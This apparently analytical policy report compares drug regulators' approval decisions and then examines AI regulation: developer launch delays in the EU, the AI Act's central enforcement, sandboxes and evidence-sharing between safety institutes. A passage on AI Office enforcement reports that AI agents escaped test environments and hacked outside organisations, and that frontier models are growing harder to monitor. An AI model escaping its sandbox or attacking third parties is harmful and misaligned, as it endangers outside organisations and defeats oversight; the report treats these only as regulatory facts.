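| Different treatments were already available in the two regions | 4 |
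| The agencies interpreted the same data differently | 34 |

In ten of the 13 cases decided by programme rules, the EMA refused because the drug was too far along in development. Most of these refusals came in PRIME's first two years. In the seven cases with different data, the company's two requests were 16 months apart on average, compared with five months where the data were the same.

Giving both agencies the same data would therefore have removed at most 12 percent of the disagreements. Unlike many AI evaluators, the experts mostly had the same evidence. The agencies differed only in interpretation on 34 products, of which the EMA refused 23 and the FDA refused 11. Seven of the 34 were cancer drugs, all of which the FDA approved and the EMA refused. The officials disagreed about whether there were enough data, whether the early results were strong enough, or whether the trial had measured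 something that matters to patients.

These disagreements hurt companies less than a refused approval would, since a drug without special status can still reach the market. But agencies also disagree about whether to approve drugs on weak evidence. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis, 2020) examined 21 uses of cancer drugs that at least one agency had approved on incomplete evidence. The European decisions date from 2009 to 2013, and most applications to the two agencies relied on the same main trials. Both agencies approved 16 of the 21 uses, the FDA alone approved four, and the EMA alone approved one.

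Even when both agencies approved a drug, they often disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient. In 12 of the 16 joint approvals, one agency gave a regular approval while the other, relying on the same trials, demanded further studies as a condition. Neither agency was always the one that wanted more evidence.

*FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to Australia and Japan. It covered 36 cancer drugs that the FDA approved before any other regulator, between 2019 and 2023, through a pathway for preliminary evidence. By January 2025 the EMA had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. Most of the trials had no control group, and nearly all of those the FDA relied on had fewer than 200 patients. The later agencies generally used the same measure of benefit as the FDA, usually whether tumours shrank. The EMA often used later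 results from the same trial, with a median gap of 136 days, and often defined the group of patients more broadly. Japan gave 14 of its 15 approvals through its standard pathway and relied on separate analyses of Japanese patients.

Kim and colleagues put a drug in the same category whether an agency had rejected it or never received an application, so the missing approvals are not necessarily refusals. Their evidence on how agencies interpret a trial is more useful than their approval counts.

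### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its American developer, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same entry criteria. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) reports that Biogen stopped both trials early, in March 2019, because an interim analysis predicted failure. Six months later Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong and that one trial had succeeded.

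In that trial, patients on the high dose worsened by 1.35 points on a dementia scale, compared with 1.74 points for those on a placebo. Their decline was 22 percent slower, but the 0.39-point difference was less than the smallest step on the scale. The other trial found no significant benefit. Across both trials, brain scans showed swelling in 35 percent of high-dose patients, and about a quarter of those with swelling had symptoms.

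The FDA's outside advisers voted overwhelmingly against approval in November 2020. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, using a pathway that accepts a surrogate measure, a test result that stands in for a benefit patients would notice. The surrogate was the fall in amyloid, and the FDA had not asked its advisers whether that was acceptable. It gave Biogen nine years to complete a trial to confirm that patients benefited.

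The EMA assessed the same two trials and recommended refusal in December 2021. According to *Aduhelm*, its page on the drug, the agency accepted that the drug reduces amyloid but considered the link to clinical improvement unproven. It also found the trial results conflicting and was concerned that the brain abnormalities could cause harm. Biogen asked for a re-examination, then withdrew its application in April 2022.

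Both agencies accepted that aducanumab reduced amyloid, but they disagreed about whether that was enough to approve it. The best argument for the EMA's position is that the drug removed about as much amyloid in the failed trial as in the successful one, yet patients in the failed trial did no better. A defender of the FDA could reply that the benefit may take longer than 18 months to appear. Lecanemab, a similar antibody, later slowed decline by 27 percent in a large trial. The FDA fully approved lecanemab in 2023, and the EMA first rejected it but reversed its position in November 2024. Lecanemab's success makes amyloid a more plausible target, but it does not show that aducanumab worked.

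The FDA was divided. Its statisticians had judged the data unfavourably, as the EMA later did, and three of its outside advisers resigned over the approval. A congressional investigation concluded in December 2022 that the process was "rife with irregularities", including unusually close collaboration between the agency and Biogen. A concordance study would count this as one disagreement between two regulators, although many of the FDA's own experts shared the EMA's view.

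Approval by the more lenient agency did not help Biogen much. Several large American hospital systems declined to offer the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in approved trials. Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, and said the decision was "not related to any safety or efficacy concerns". The trial could have shown which agency was right, but it will now never produce a full result.

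### Drugs that companies never submitted

Companies choose where to apply, which can make regulators appear to agree more than they would if every regulator judged every drug. If a company does not apply to the EMA because it expects a refusal, the record shows no disagreement.

*Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) gives the best indication of how much this might matter. An orphan drug treats a rare disease and earns its developer special incentives, such as a period without competition. Ding and colleagues checked whether Europe had also authorised the 814 orphan approvals that the FDA granted between 2011 and 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. By the end of 2023 the EU had authorised 235 of them as orphan drugs and 308 without orphan status. The remaining 271, or 33 percent, had no European authorisation.

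The EMA had refused only nine of those 271. Companies had withdrawn 11 applications during review, 19 authorisations had ended or were suspended, and another 30 were approved in 2024 and 2025. Ding and colleagues conclude that companies had never submitted the remaining 202 for that use.

We can roughly estimate the selection effect from these figures. Companies applied in Europe for 612 of the 814 uses, and 592 of those were authorised at some point. Counting the 11 withdrawn applications as refusals, concordance among the submitted uses was about 97 percent. Across all 814 uses, it would have been 73 percent if the EMA had refused the other 202 and about 97 percent if it had approved them.

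Ding and colleagues think that most of the missing applications had commercial causes. European governments hold down prices, and a company has to negotiate payment country by country, which may not be worthwhile for a few hundred patients. Small companies were much less likely than large ones to have European authorisation, which fits this explanation. But a small company with a weak trial might also not apply because it expects a refusal, and the data don't show which motive was responsible. Ding and colleagues also note that the FDA may have approved many orphan drugs on less certain evidence. If commerce was the main reason, the true figure is probably nearer 97 than 73 percent, but nobody has tested this by asking European assessors to judge the missing drugs.

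The study of expedited status has the same problem. Only 21 percent of requests for breakthrough status had a matching request to the EMA, and 43 percent of PRIME requests had a matching one to the FDA, so nobody knows how the other agency would have judged the rest.

One partial remedy is to start from refusals. *New drug submissions in Canada* took drugs that Canada's regulator had rejected, or that companies had withdrawn there, and looked up what the FDA and EMA had decided. This catches disagreements that a list of approvals would miss, but it still leaves out drugs that companies never submitted in Canada.

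### What brought the agencies closer

An EMA official quoted by Brennan attributes the high rate of agreement on new medicines to closer cooperation since 2003. The 107 applications all date from 2014 to 2016, so they cannot be compared with an earlier period to confirm this. Other evidence is needed to show whether each form of cooperation increases agreement.

Common technical guidelines are the oldest part of the system. Regulators and drug companies write them together in the International Council for Harmonisation, which covers matters such as trial design and the organisation of applications. Nobody has measured how much the guidelines increase agreement between regulators, but rules on testing medicines in children provide indirect evidence. Both the EU and the United States can require companies to study a new drug in children, although the US law exempts orphan drugs and is narrower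 in scope. Christiansen, De Bruin and Hallgreen (2022), in *Mandatory requirements for pediatric drug development in the EU and the US*, looked at drugs approved in both places between 2010 and 2018. The EU required studies for 185 uses and the United States for 82. For 83 percent of the 131 uses that fell under both laws, however, the two agencies set similar requirements. The agencies have also had a joint working group on children's medicines since 2007, so similar laws may not fully explain the agreement.

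Parallel scientific advice lets a company consult the FDA and EMA together while planning its trials. About 35 days into the procedure, the agencies compare their views in private and send the company preliminary comments. The company and both agencies meet about a month later. Each agency then gives its own written advice, with no promise that the two will agree. *EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice* (Thor, Vetter and colleagues, 2023), written by people who help to run the programme, reports that it often brings the advice closer together but that its benefits are "not easy to quantify". Companies completed only 22 of these procedures from 2017 to 2021, too few to explain much of the agreement on hundreds of approvals.

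Better figures exist for advice from the EMA alone. *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* reports that from 2008 to 2012, 85 percent of applications succeeded when their developers had complied with the agency's advice, compared with 41 percent of the others. Part of that gap may exist because companies with better drugs or more money find it easier to run the trials the agency wants.

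The FDA and EU authorities also accept many of each other's factory inspections. This avoids duplicate visits and gives both sides the same facts about how a company makes a drug. The inspections do not show whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which is what the agencies most often disagree about.

In two schemes, regulators go further and share the review itself. In Project Orbis, which began in 2019, the FDA reviews cancer drugs alongside regulators from Australia, Canada, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. The EMA is not a full member. In the Access Consortium, regulators from Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK divide up the technical parts of an application and check each other's work. In both schemes, each regulator still makes its own decision.

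*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) compiles figures on how the schemes changed timing. The table shows the difference in median days between drugs inside each scheme and comparable drugs outside it. The filing delay is the time between a company's application to the first regulator, usually the FDA, and its application in the country shown.

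| Country | Access: filing delay | Access: review time | Orbis: filing delay | Orbis: review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −374 | −27 | −395 | +23 |
| Canada | −272 | −5 | −165 | −77 |
| Singapore | −347 | −86 | −39 | −94 |
| Switzerland | −257 | −102 | −233 | −120 |

In most cases, the main effect was that companies applied sooner, not that regulators worked faster. But companies decide which drugs to enter and may choose those they already planned to launch quickly, so the schemes may not have caused the whole difference.

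None of these figures measures agreement. Skerritt and colleagues, who include staff of the drug company Eli Lilly, mention other studies in which Orbis raised concordance but give no numbers. An increase is plausible. When a company applies to two agencies a year apart, the second may see longer follow-up or an extra trial, as the EMA often did with cancer drugs. Simultaneous applications remove that cause of disagreement. But the most common form of Orbis review starts after the FDA has approved the drug, so the partner regulator already knows the FDA's decision.

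### Agreement by copying

Under a reliance scheme, a regulator gives significant weight to another agency's assessment when it makes its own decision. Some regulators go further and accept the foreign decision itself. The UK's international recognition procedure has a 60-day fast route, Recognition A. According to Skerritt and colleagues, the products that cannot use it include medicines with a first-in-class active substance, orphan drugs, cell therapies, drugs with only conditional approval abroad, and drugs whose trials had no control group. They want Britain to relax these exclusions so that patients get new drugs sooner. But the exclusions keep out many of the products with the kind of early or thin evidence on which the FDA and EMA disagree most.

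Smaller regulators rely more heavily on other agencies' decisions. In a survey covering 70 countries, 71 percent used the EMA as a reference, according to *Reliance into Action*. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* reports that 13 of 20 regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean accept foreign approvals or use them to shorten their own reviews. Relying on another agency saves scarce staff time, and it can work well if that agency had good evidence and the local regulator can respond when new evidence emerges.

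Relying on a reference agency also spreads that agency's mistakes. Durán, Cañás and colleagues (2021), in *Potential negative impact of reputed regulators' decisions on the approval status*, looked at whether seven Latin American countries approved cancer drugs that the EMA had approved. For 17 of the drugs the EMA approved between 2009 and 2013, there was still no evidence years later that they helped patients live longer. Six of the seven countries approved more than 70 percent of those 17.

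Durán and colleagues also looked at 27 drugs that the EMA approved from 2014 to 2016. Thirteen had no supporting trial or none with a low risk of bias. Colombia approved nine of these 13 but only six of the other 14, and Brazil approved 11 from each group. Six of the seven countries approved a larger share of the drugs with weaker evidence. The numbers are small, and companies may not have applied everywhere, but these figures show no sign that local reviewers screened out poor evidence. If Colombia or Peru approves a drug automatically because the EMA did, one more regulator agrees, but no one has checked the drug again.

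## Do developers avoid strict markets or build to the strictest rule?

A drug company that expects a refusal or poor sales in Europe can decide not to apply there. An AI developer can also stay out of a strict market, but it has milder options, such as launching there later, offering a reduced version there, or applying the strictest country's rule to all its users. None of these options requires a lenient regulator. Large American developers have delayed products in the EU and released some of them in reduced form, but none has left the EU.

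### What decides the choice

The choice depends mainly on the size of the market, the cost of a separate version and the expected penalty for breaking the rule. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and would earn €300 million a year in the EU before any cost of complying. A reduced version for the EU would cost €80 million a year to build and maintain, and would cut the EU profit by a fifth because customers like it less. Applying the EU's rule to every user would cost €50 million in compliance work and €60 million in lost sales outside the EU.

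The developer could also ignore the rule. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). For this developer, the maximum is €600 million. If it had a 25 percent chance of receiving the full fine each year, ignoring the rule would cost it an average of €150 million a year.

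The table shows the yearly gain from each choice, compared with leaving the EU. Each of the last three columns changes one number in the starting case.

| Choice | Starting case | Separate version costs €20m | Chance of fine is 10% | EU profit is €50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Reduced version for the EU | €160m | **€220m** | €160m | −€40m |
| EU rule for everyone | **€190m** | €190m | €190m | −€60m |
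| Ignore the rule | €150m | €150m | **€240m** | −€100m |

With the original costs, the developer leaves the EU if its profit there is below €100 million, offers a reduced version if the profit is between €100 million and €150 million, and applies the rule worldwide if it is above €150 million. In the starting case, the developer does best by ignoring the rule if the chance of a full fine is below about 18 percent. The example leaves out the AI Office's power to withdraw a model from the market, which would also cost a developer that ignored the rule its EU profit.

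A three-month delay would cost this developer about €75 million in EU profit. The delay is worthwhile if it saves more than that, perhaps because a regulator clarifies an uncertain rule in the meantime. But companies also stagger launches to translate a product, sign up local partners or spread out demand for computing power, so a late launch alone is weak evidence that a law caused the delay.

### Meta's assistant and Llama models

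Meta's dispute over training on Europeans' posts led to the best-known delay. In June 2024, Meta paused that training at the Irish regulator's request and also postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. Tech Monitor reported that the company said the regulators' demands would give users "a second-rate experience".

That summer Meta also decided to withhold from the EU its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. Their licences gave no rights to people or companies based there, although Meta still offered Europeans its text-only models. Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU* reports that the company blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

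Meta AI reached the EU in 2025, a year and a half after its American launch. Meta blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system" for the wait, according to Agence Europe. The Irish request and the complaints behind it confirm that Meta's legal problem was real. But the request concerned training, and Meta solved the problem by launching an assistant whose model was not trained on EU users' data from Meta's services. Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* describes the result as a reduced product. Meta could probably have released something similar earlier, so part of the delay was its own choice.

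Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the decision a "stunning open declaration" of anticompetitive behaviour. Both had a stake in the dispute, since Apple wanted looser rules and Vestager enforced the existing ones.

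### Was Muse kept out of Europe?

Muse is a personal agent that can book trips, manage email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 in the United States only, according to PPC Land. Canada was next, about three months before the EU, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) reported that British users got it on 24 November. Meta announced the EU launch on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026).

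Muse therefore reached the EU 90 days after the United States and 13 days after Britain. Neither *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) nor *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives a reason for the delay. The AI Act is unlikely to explain most of it, because Britain has no such law and still waited 77 days. Privacy law is a more likely cause, since Britain's is nearly the same as the EU's. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta's Personal AI Agents Face EU Data and Profiling Rules* had predicted that Muse's compliance in Europe would depend on its controls over memory, consent and the reuse of data.

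Competition law gave Meta another possible motive for the delay. In June, the European Commission ordered the company to let rival AI assistants use WhatsApp for free (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Muse also works inside WhatsApp, so Meta might have hesitated to offer it in a market where competitors had the same access. However, no available evidence connects the order to the delay, and iTouch.hu notes that Muse is not currently one of the services that the Digital Markets Act subjects to extra duties.

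An ordinary staged launch would explain the dates just as well. The EU version combines global services with local partners, according to GeekRadar, and signing up partners takes time.

There is little sign that Meta weakened Muse for Europeans. The EU version runs on the same family of models, Muse Spark. GeekRadar reports that Meta trains on users' conversations by default, though users can opt out and Meta excludes interactions that contain private messages. Meta had not confirmed whether the WhatsApp version would work throughout the EU.

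Public concern did not keep the agent out of Britain and the EU either. Hutchinson describes a user who unknowingly gave Muse permission to sell belongings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse then sold them and arranged a pickup at the user's home. In November, Reuters reported that Muse agents had read encrypted messages in other apps, including Signal, without explicit permission. Meta launched the agent in both markets within three weeks of that report.

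Meta declined a request from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to test Muse jointly before the British launch, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*. British officials were worried about consumer protection and personal data. The test was voluntary, so Meta could refuse it and still enter the market, much as Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

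Meta's delay in launching in Europe fell from about 18 months for its assistant to three months for Muse, even though the EU gained the power to fine model providers between the two launches. Two products are too few to establish a trend. The European Data Protection Board had answered some of the legal questions behind the earlier dispute, which may have made the Muse launch easier.

### Who signed the EU code of practice

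The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code.

| What the developer signed | Developers |
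|---|---|
| All three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

The Commission promises signatories of the EU code of practice a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing therefore lowers a developer's expected penalty, but developers that do not sign are still bound by the Act and must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

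xAI explained its partial signature by saying that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It still has to satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means. Meta signed nothing and launched Muse in the EU anyway, so refusing the code is a poor indicator that a developer plans to leave. The Chinese companies may have had less reason to sign, because much of their reach abroad comes from weights that people download and run themselves.

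The list also doesn't show how much the signatories changed their practices. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. A company can produce such a comparison by describing what it already does. Better evidence would be a test or safeguard that OpenAI added because of the code and then used outside Europe.

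### Which changes spread worldwide

The clearest worldwide change in 2026 followed a US Commerce Department order restricting Fable 5. Anthropic then added a classifier that now applies to every user. X's limits on Grok's photo editing also applied everywhere, but so many governments had objected that nobody can attribute the limits to one jurisdiction's rule.

Public pressure can have the same effect without a regulator. Meta launched an image tool called Muse Image on 7 July 2026 and announced three days later that it was discontinuing the feature, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). Users and organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, had criticised its use of publicly posted content.

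Companies often keep a change local when they can make it in a contract or a settings menu. *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) found that Muse's British terms give consumers far more protection than its American ones. DeepSeek gave Koreans an opt-out from training that its European terms lacked. Outside AI, Meta committed to offering EU users a version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised advertising from January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025).

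A change to the model itself is much harder to confine to one country, because a separate version may need its own training and testing. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models, among other things, to test for dangerous behaviour and protect the weights from theft. That work also covers users outside the EU, though only the EU has a right to the resulting reports.

Developers can more easily limit their compliance with other duties under the Act to the EU. International Business Times' *Europe Starts Enforcing Its AI Act* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies are already changing in response to the law, which requires them to make it clearer when people are dealing with AI. A developer can display an AI notice in Germany and leave it out in Brazil, so such changes are weak evidence that EU rules are spreading.

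### The case for a Brussels effect in AI

The Brussels effect means that companies apply the EU's rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. Smith and colleagues predicted in 2024 that large companies would not avoid the EU permanently. They thought most commercial American models might therefore follow the EU's rules on systemic risk, whatever the United States decided.

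The leading American developers still serve the EU, as predicted, and most have signed the code. Their staying does not prove that they apply EU rules elsewhere, though they probably do for duties attached to the model itself.

Smith and colleagues also saw American policy moving in a similar direction, because President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The voluntary accord of September 2026 lets companies police themselves, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

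In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, written about five months before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, Christoph (2026) argues more cautiously that EU rules will spread only if one set of tests and documents costs a developer less than a separate set for each country. If the AI Office accepts reports in any format, other governments will design their own forms and developers may have to prepare five different sets. Even a cheap common set would mainly appeal to countries that import AI. Governments that want their own AI industry may prefer domestic tests despite the higher cost.

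Lancieri and colleagues expect no Brussels effect in AI, because governments want to set their own rules. The survey of twenty middle powers supports them on legislation, since only South Korea has joined the EU in requiring developers to evaluate their models. But a company can follow EU rules even in countries that have not copied them, so the survey is stronger evidence against governments copying the EU than against companies applying its rules elsewhere.

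The EU is also seeking an international agreement, which suggests that it does not expect the market alone to spread its rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections of November 2026. Brussels hoped that a weakened President Trump and public anger at technology companies would help. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saw an opportunity to work with the new Congress but expected this to take time.

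Much will depend on enforcement. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies had changed since. These requests raise the expected penalty for ignoring the law, but a fine is still several steps away.

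Campaigners who wrote to EU leaders that month warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check developers' statements about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a developer could sign the code, stay in the EU and do less than it promised.

### Do threats to leave change the rules?

A threat to leave is credible only if the developer would be better off elsewhere. The developer in the starting case would lose €190 million a year by leaving, so a government that knew its figures could ignore the threat. A developer with only €50 million in EU profit might well leave, but its departure would usually matter less to the EU. A threat to delay is more believable, because a delay costs the company much less and Meta has shown that it will follow through.

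Meta's delay in 2024 did not loosen the GDPR. When it paused its training plans, the company publicly called the Irish request "a step backwards for European innovation". The Board's later opinion on AI training helped Meta, but it only interpreted the existing law.

In 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital policy, said that the EU would ease its AI requirements to support Europe's competitiveness, according to *EU Loosens AI Regulations*. Meta adjusted quickly to the new approach. Virkkunen may have feared that American products would arrive late or not at all, but she may also have wanted to help European developers grow. Easing the rules would have served either aim, so the announcement is not evidence that a threat to leave worked.

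Developers can also ask their home government to apply pressure, which doesn't require them to give up any sales. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. The Commission has kept the code in place. That is only one failed attempt, and successful ones can be hard to find because governments seldom admit giving way to a company or an ally. Records of what developers told officials before a rule changed would be better evidence than public threats, since an influential company may never need to make threats publicly.

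## Which arrangements for AI would remove the reward for choosing a lenient regulator?

Choosing a lenient regulator benefits a developer only if that regulator's decision has effects abroad. Governments could remove this reward by letting one body decide for all of them, or by sharing evidence while deciding separately. They could also agree on common test methods, or recognise each other's approvals under strict conditions.

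| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can object | What evidence they share | Does a refusal follow the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central decision | One body for all the countries | National authorities can ask for action but have no veto | One file, held by the central body | Yes, in every country covered |
| Shared evidence | Each government | Nobody | Methods and some results | No, though others may hear of it |
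| Common methods | Each government | Those who write the standard, before they adopt it | Comparable results | No |
| Recognition | The first authority to approve | The other authorities, if the agreement lets them | The full assessment, if the agreement requires it | Only if the agreement provides for it |

### One regulator for models in the EU

The EU has gone furthest towards a central decision. Under the AI Act, only the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, regardless of where the developer has its European headquarters.

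The AI Office and national authorities divide responsibility for supervising AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. The AI Office also has sole charge of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

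| Product or company | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | AI Office |
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models | AI Office |
| Grok, as part of X | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that another company builds on an OpenAI model | National authorities |
| An employer that uses ChatGPT or the recruitment tool | National authorities |
| A medical device whose maker also developed the model inside it | National authorities |

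The medical device is an exception to the rule about providers that use their own models. Similar exceptions cover critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

National authorities have no veto over the AI Office, though it must notify a country's authority before it restricts or withdraws a system there. If a national authority suspects that a system under the office's supervision breaks the law, it can send a reasoned request for action. The office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, explain why. Under the GDPR, other authorities could force a reluctant lead authority to impose a higher fine, as they did in the WhatsApp case. The AI Act avoids the long disputes of that procedure but lacks its check against lenient enforcement. The EU's Court of Justice can raise or cut the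 AI Office's fines, but only where the office has imposed one.

A request must also pass through a single contact point in each country. Member states were supposed to name theirs by 2 August 2025, but only eight had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

The amendments also stop some developers from choosing who assesses their systems. Previously, the provider of a biometric system could pick any notified body. Now, if a high-risk system comes under the AI Office and needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body that acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays for it.

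Where national authorities are in charge, the Act can extend one country's restriction to the others. Under Articles 79 and 81, an authority that restricts a non-compliant system must notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act against the same system. If someone objects, the Commission decides, normally within six months of the notification. A provider whose product is banned in Spain therefore can't count on continuing to sell it in Poland. But the procedure starts only when some authority investigates the product.

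### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Before 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only engage informally with developers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now compel them to provide information and access to a model, fine them, and restrict their models. The European Commission still calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when talks are not enough.

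In its first requests, in late August, the office asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It sent additional questions to developers of models with systemic risk, Mätzler reports. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could matter for forum shopping because they let people report a developer without first persuading a national regulator to take an interest.

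On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Those incidents had happened over the summer, when AI agents got out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations. The AI Office questioned both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews article. Uuk notes that the Commission asked for more information in November, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

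*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

An investigation would test the limits of the central regulator's authority. The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the law extends that far. If they are right, developers remain free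 to run their most dangerous tests wherever the rules are most lenient.

The AI Office also has few staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The amended Act requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, and lets it recover the cost of enforcement from providers of systems that break the rules. If the money does not come, the office could be lenient because it is overworked, and no other regulator would be able to step in.

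### Sandboxes and other laws

National regulatory sandboxes for testing AI systems still offer some choice of regulator. Each member state must have at least one running, or share one with other countries, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required.

A generous interpretation of the rules in one country's regulatory sandbox could help a product in the other 26 EU countries. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, authorities do not fine a participant that follows the sandbox's guidance in good faith. Authorities and notified bodies must also take the sandbox's final report positively into account. However, a sandbox cannot relax the law, and completing one does not create a presumption that the product complies, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* explains.

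Member states that open sandboxes early do so partly to attract AI businesses, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Studies of similar schemes in finance have found that venture investment tends to rise after a country introduces one, though this may be because governments open sandboxes where a financial technology industry is already growing.

The 2026 amendments reduce this opportunity but do not remove it. The Commission must now adopt common rules on how sandboxes operate and who governs them, and the AI Office may run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. However, a company that builds on someone else's model can still apply to a national sandbox.

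Other laws still leave room to choose a lenient regulator. OpenAI's Irish office still determines who leads privacy cases against the company, but not who supervises its models under the AI Act. The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act, under which it opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026 over Grok's sexualised images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The recitals to the amending regulation allow officials to use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

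### Institutes that share evidence

AI safety institutes leave decisions to governments but could make those decisions better informed. At the first meeting of their international network, in 2024, members committed to sharing research, results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes how the British and American institutes could decide what is appropriate to share.

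Under the proposal, the institutes would share useful information by default unless it is commercially sensitive or a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. They would keep such information from the network for now, but could pass it to trusted allies. They would decide unclear cases one at a time.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the network |
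|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Test results, once the model is on the market | Test results before release |
| Software for running tests | Detailed test methods | Access to models before release |
| Definitions of AI incidents | Early research results | Model weights, training data and trade secrets |
| Lessons about running an institute | Risk estimates and forecasts | Reports of cyberattacks on developers |

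Thurnherr expects shared standards to make developers less likely to move to the countries with the weakest rules. That is plausible, because an institute with poor methods could adopt better ones. But under this scheme, most members would see the results of a pre-release test only after the release, too late to help prevent it. The scheme also gives no rights to an institute that a developer has passed over, as Anthropic passed over the British one with Mythos 5.1.

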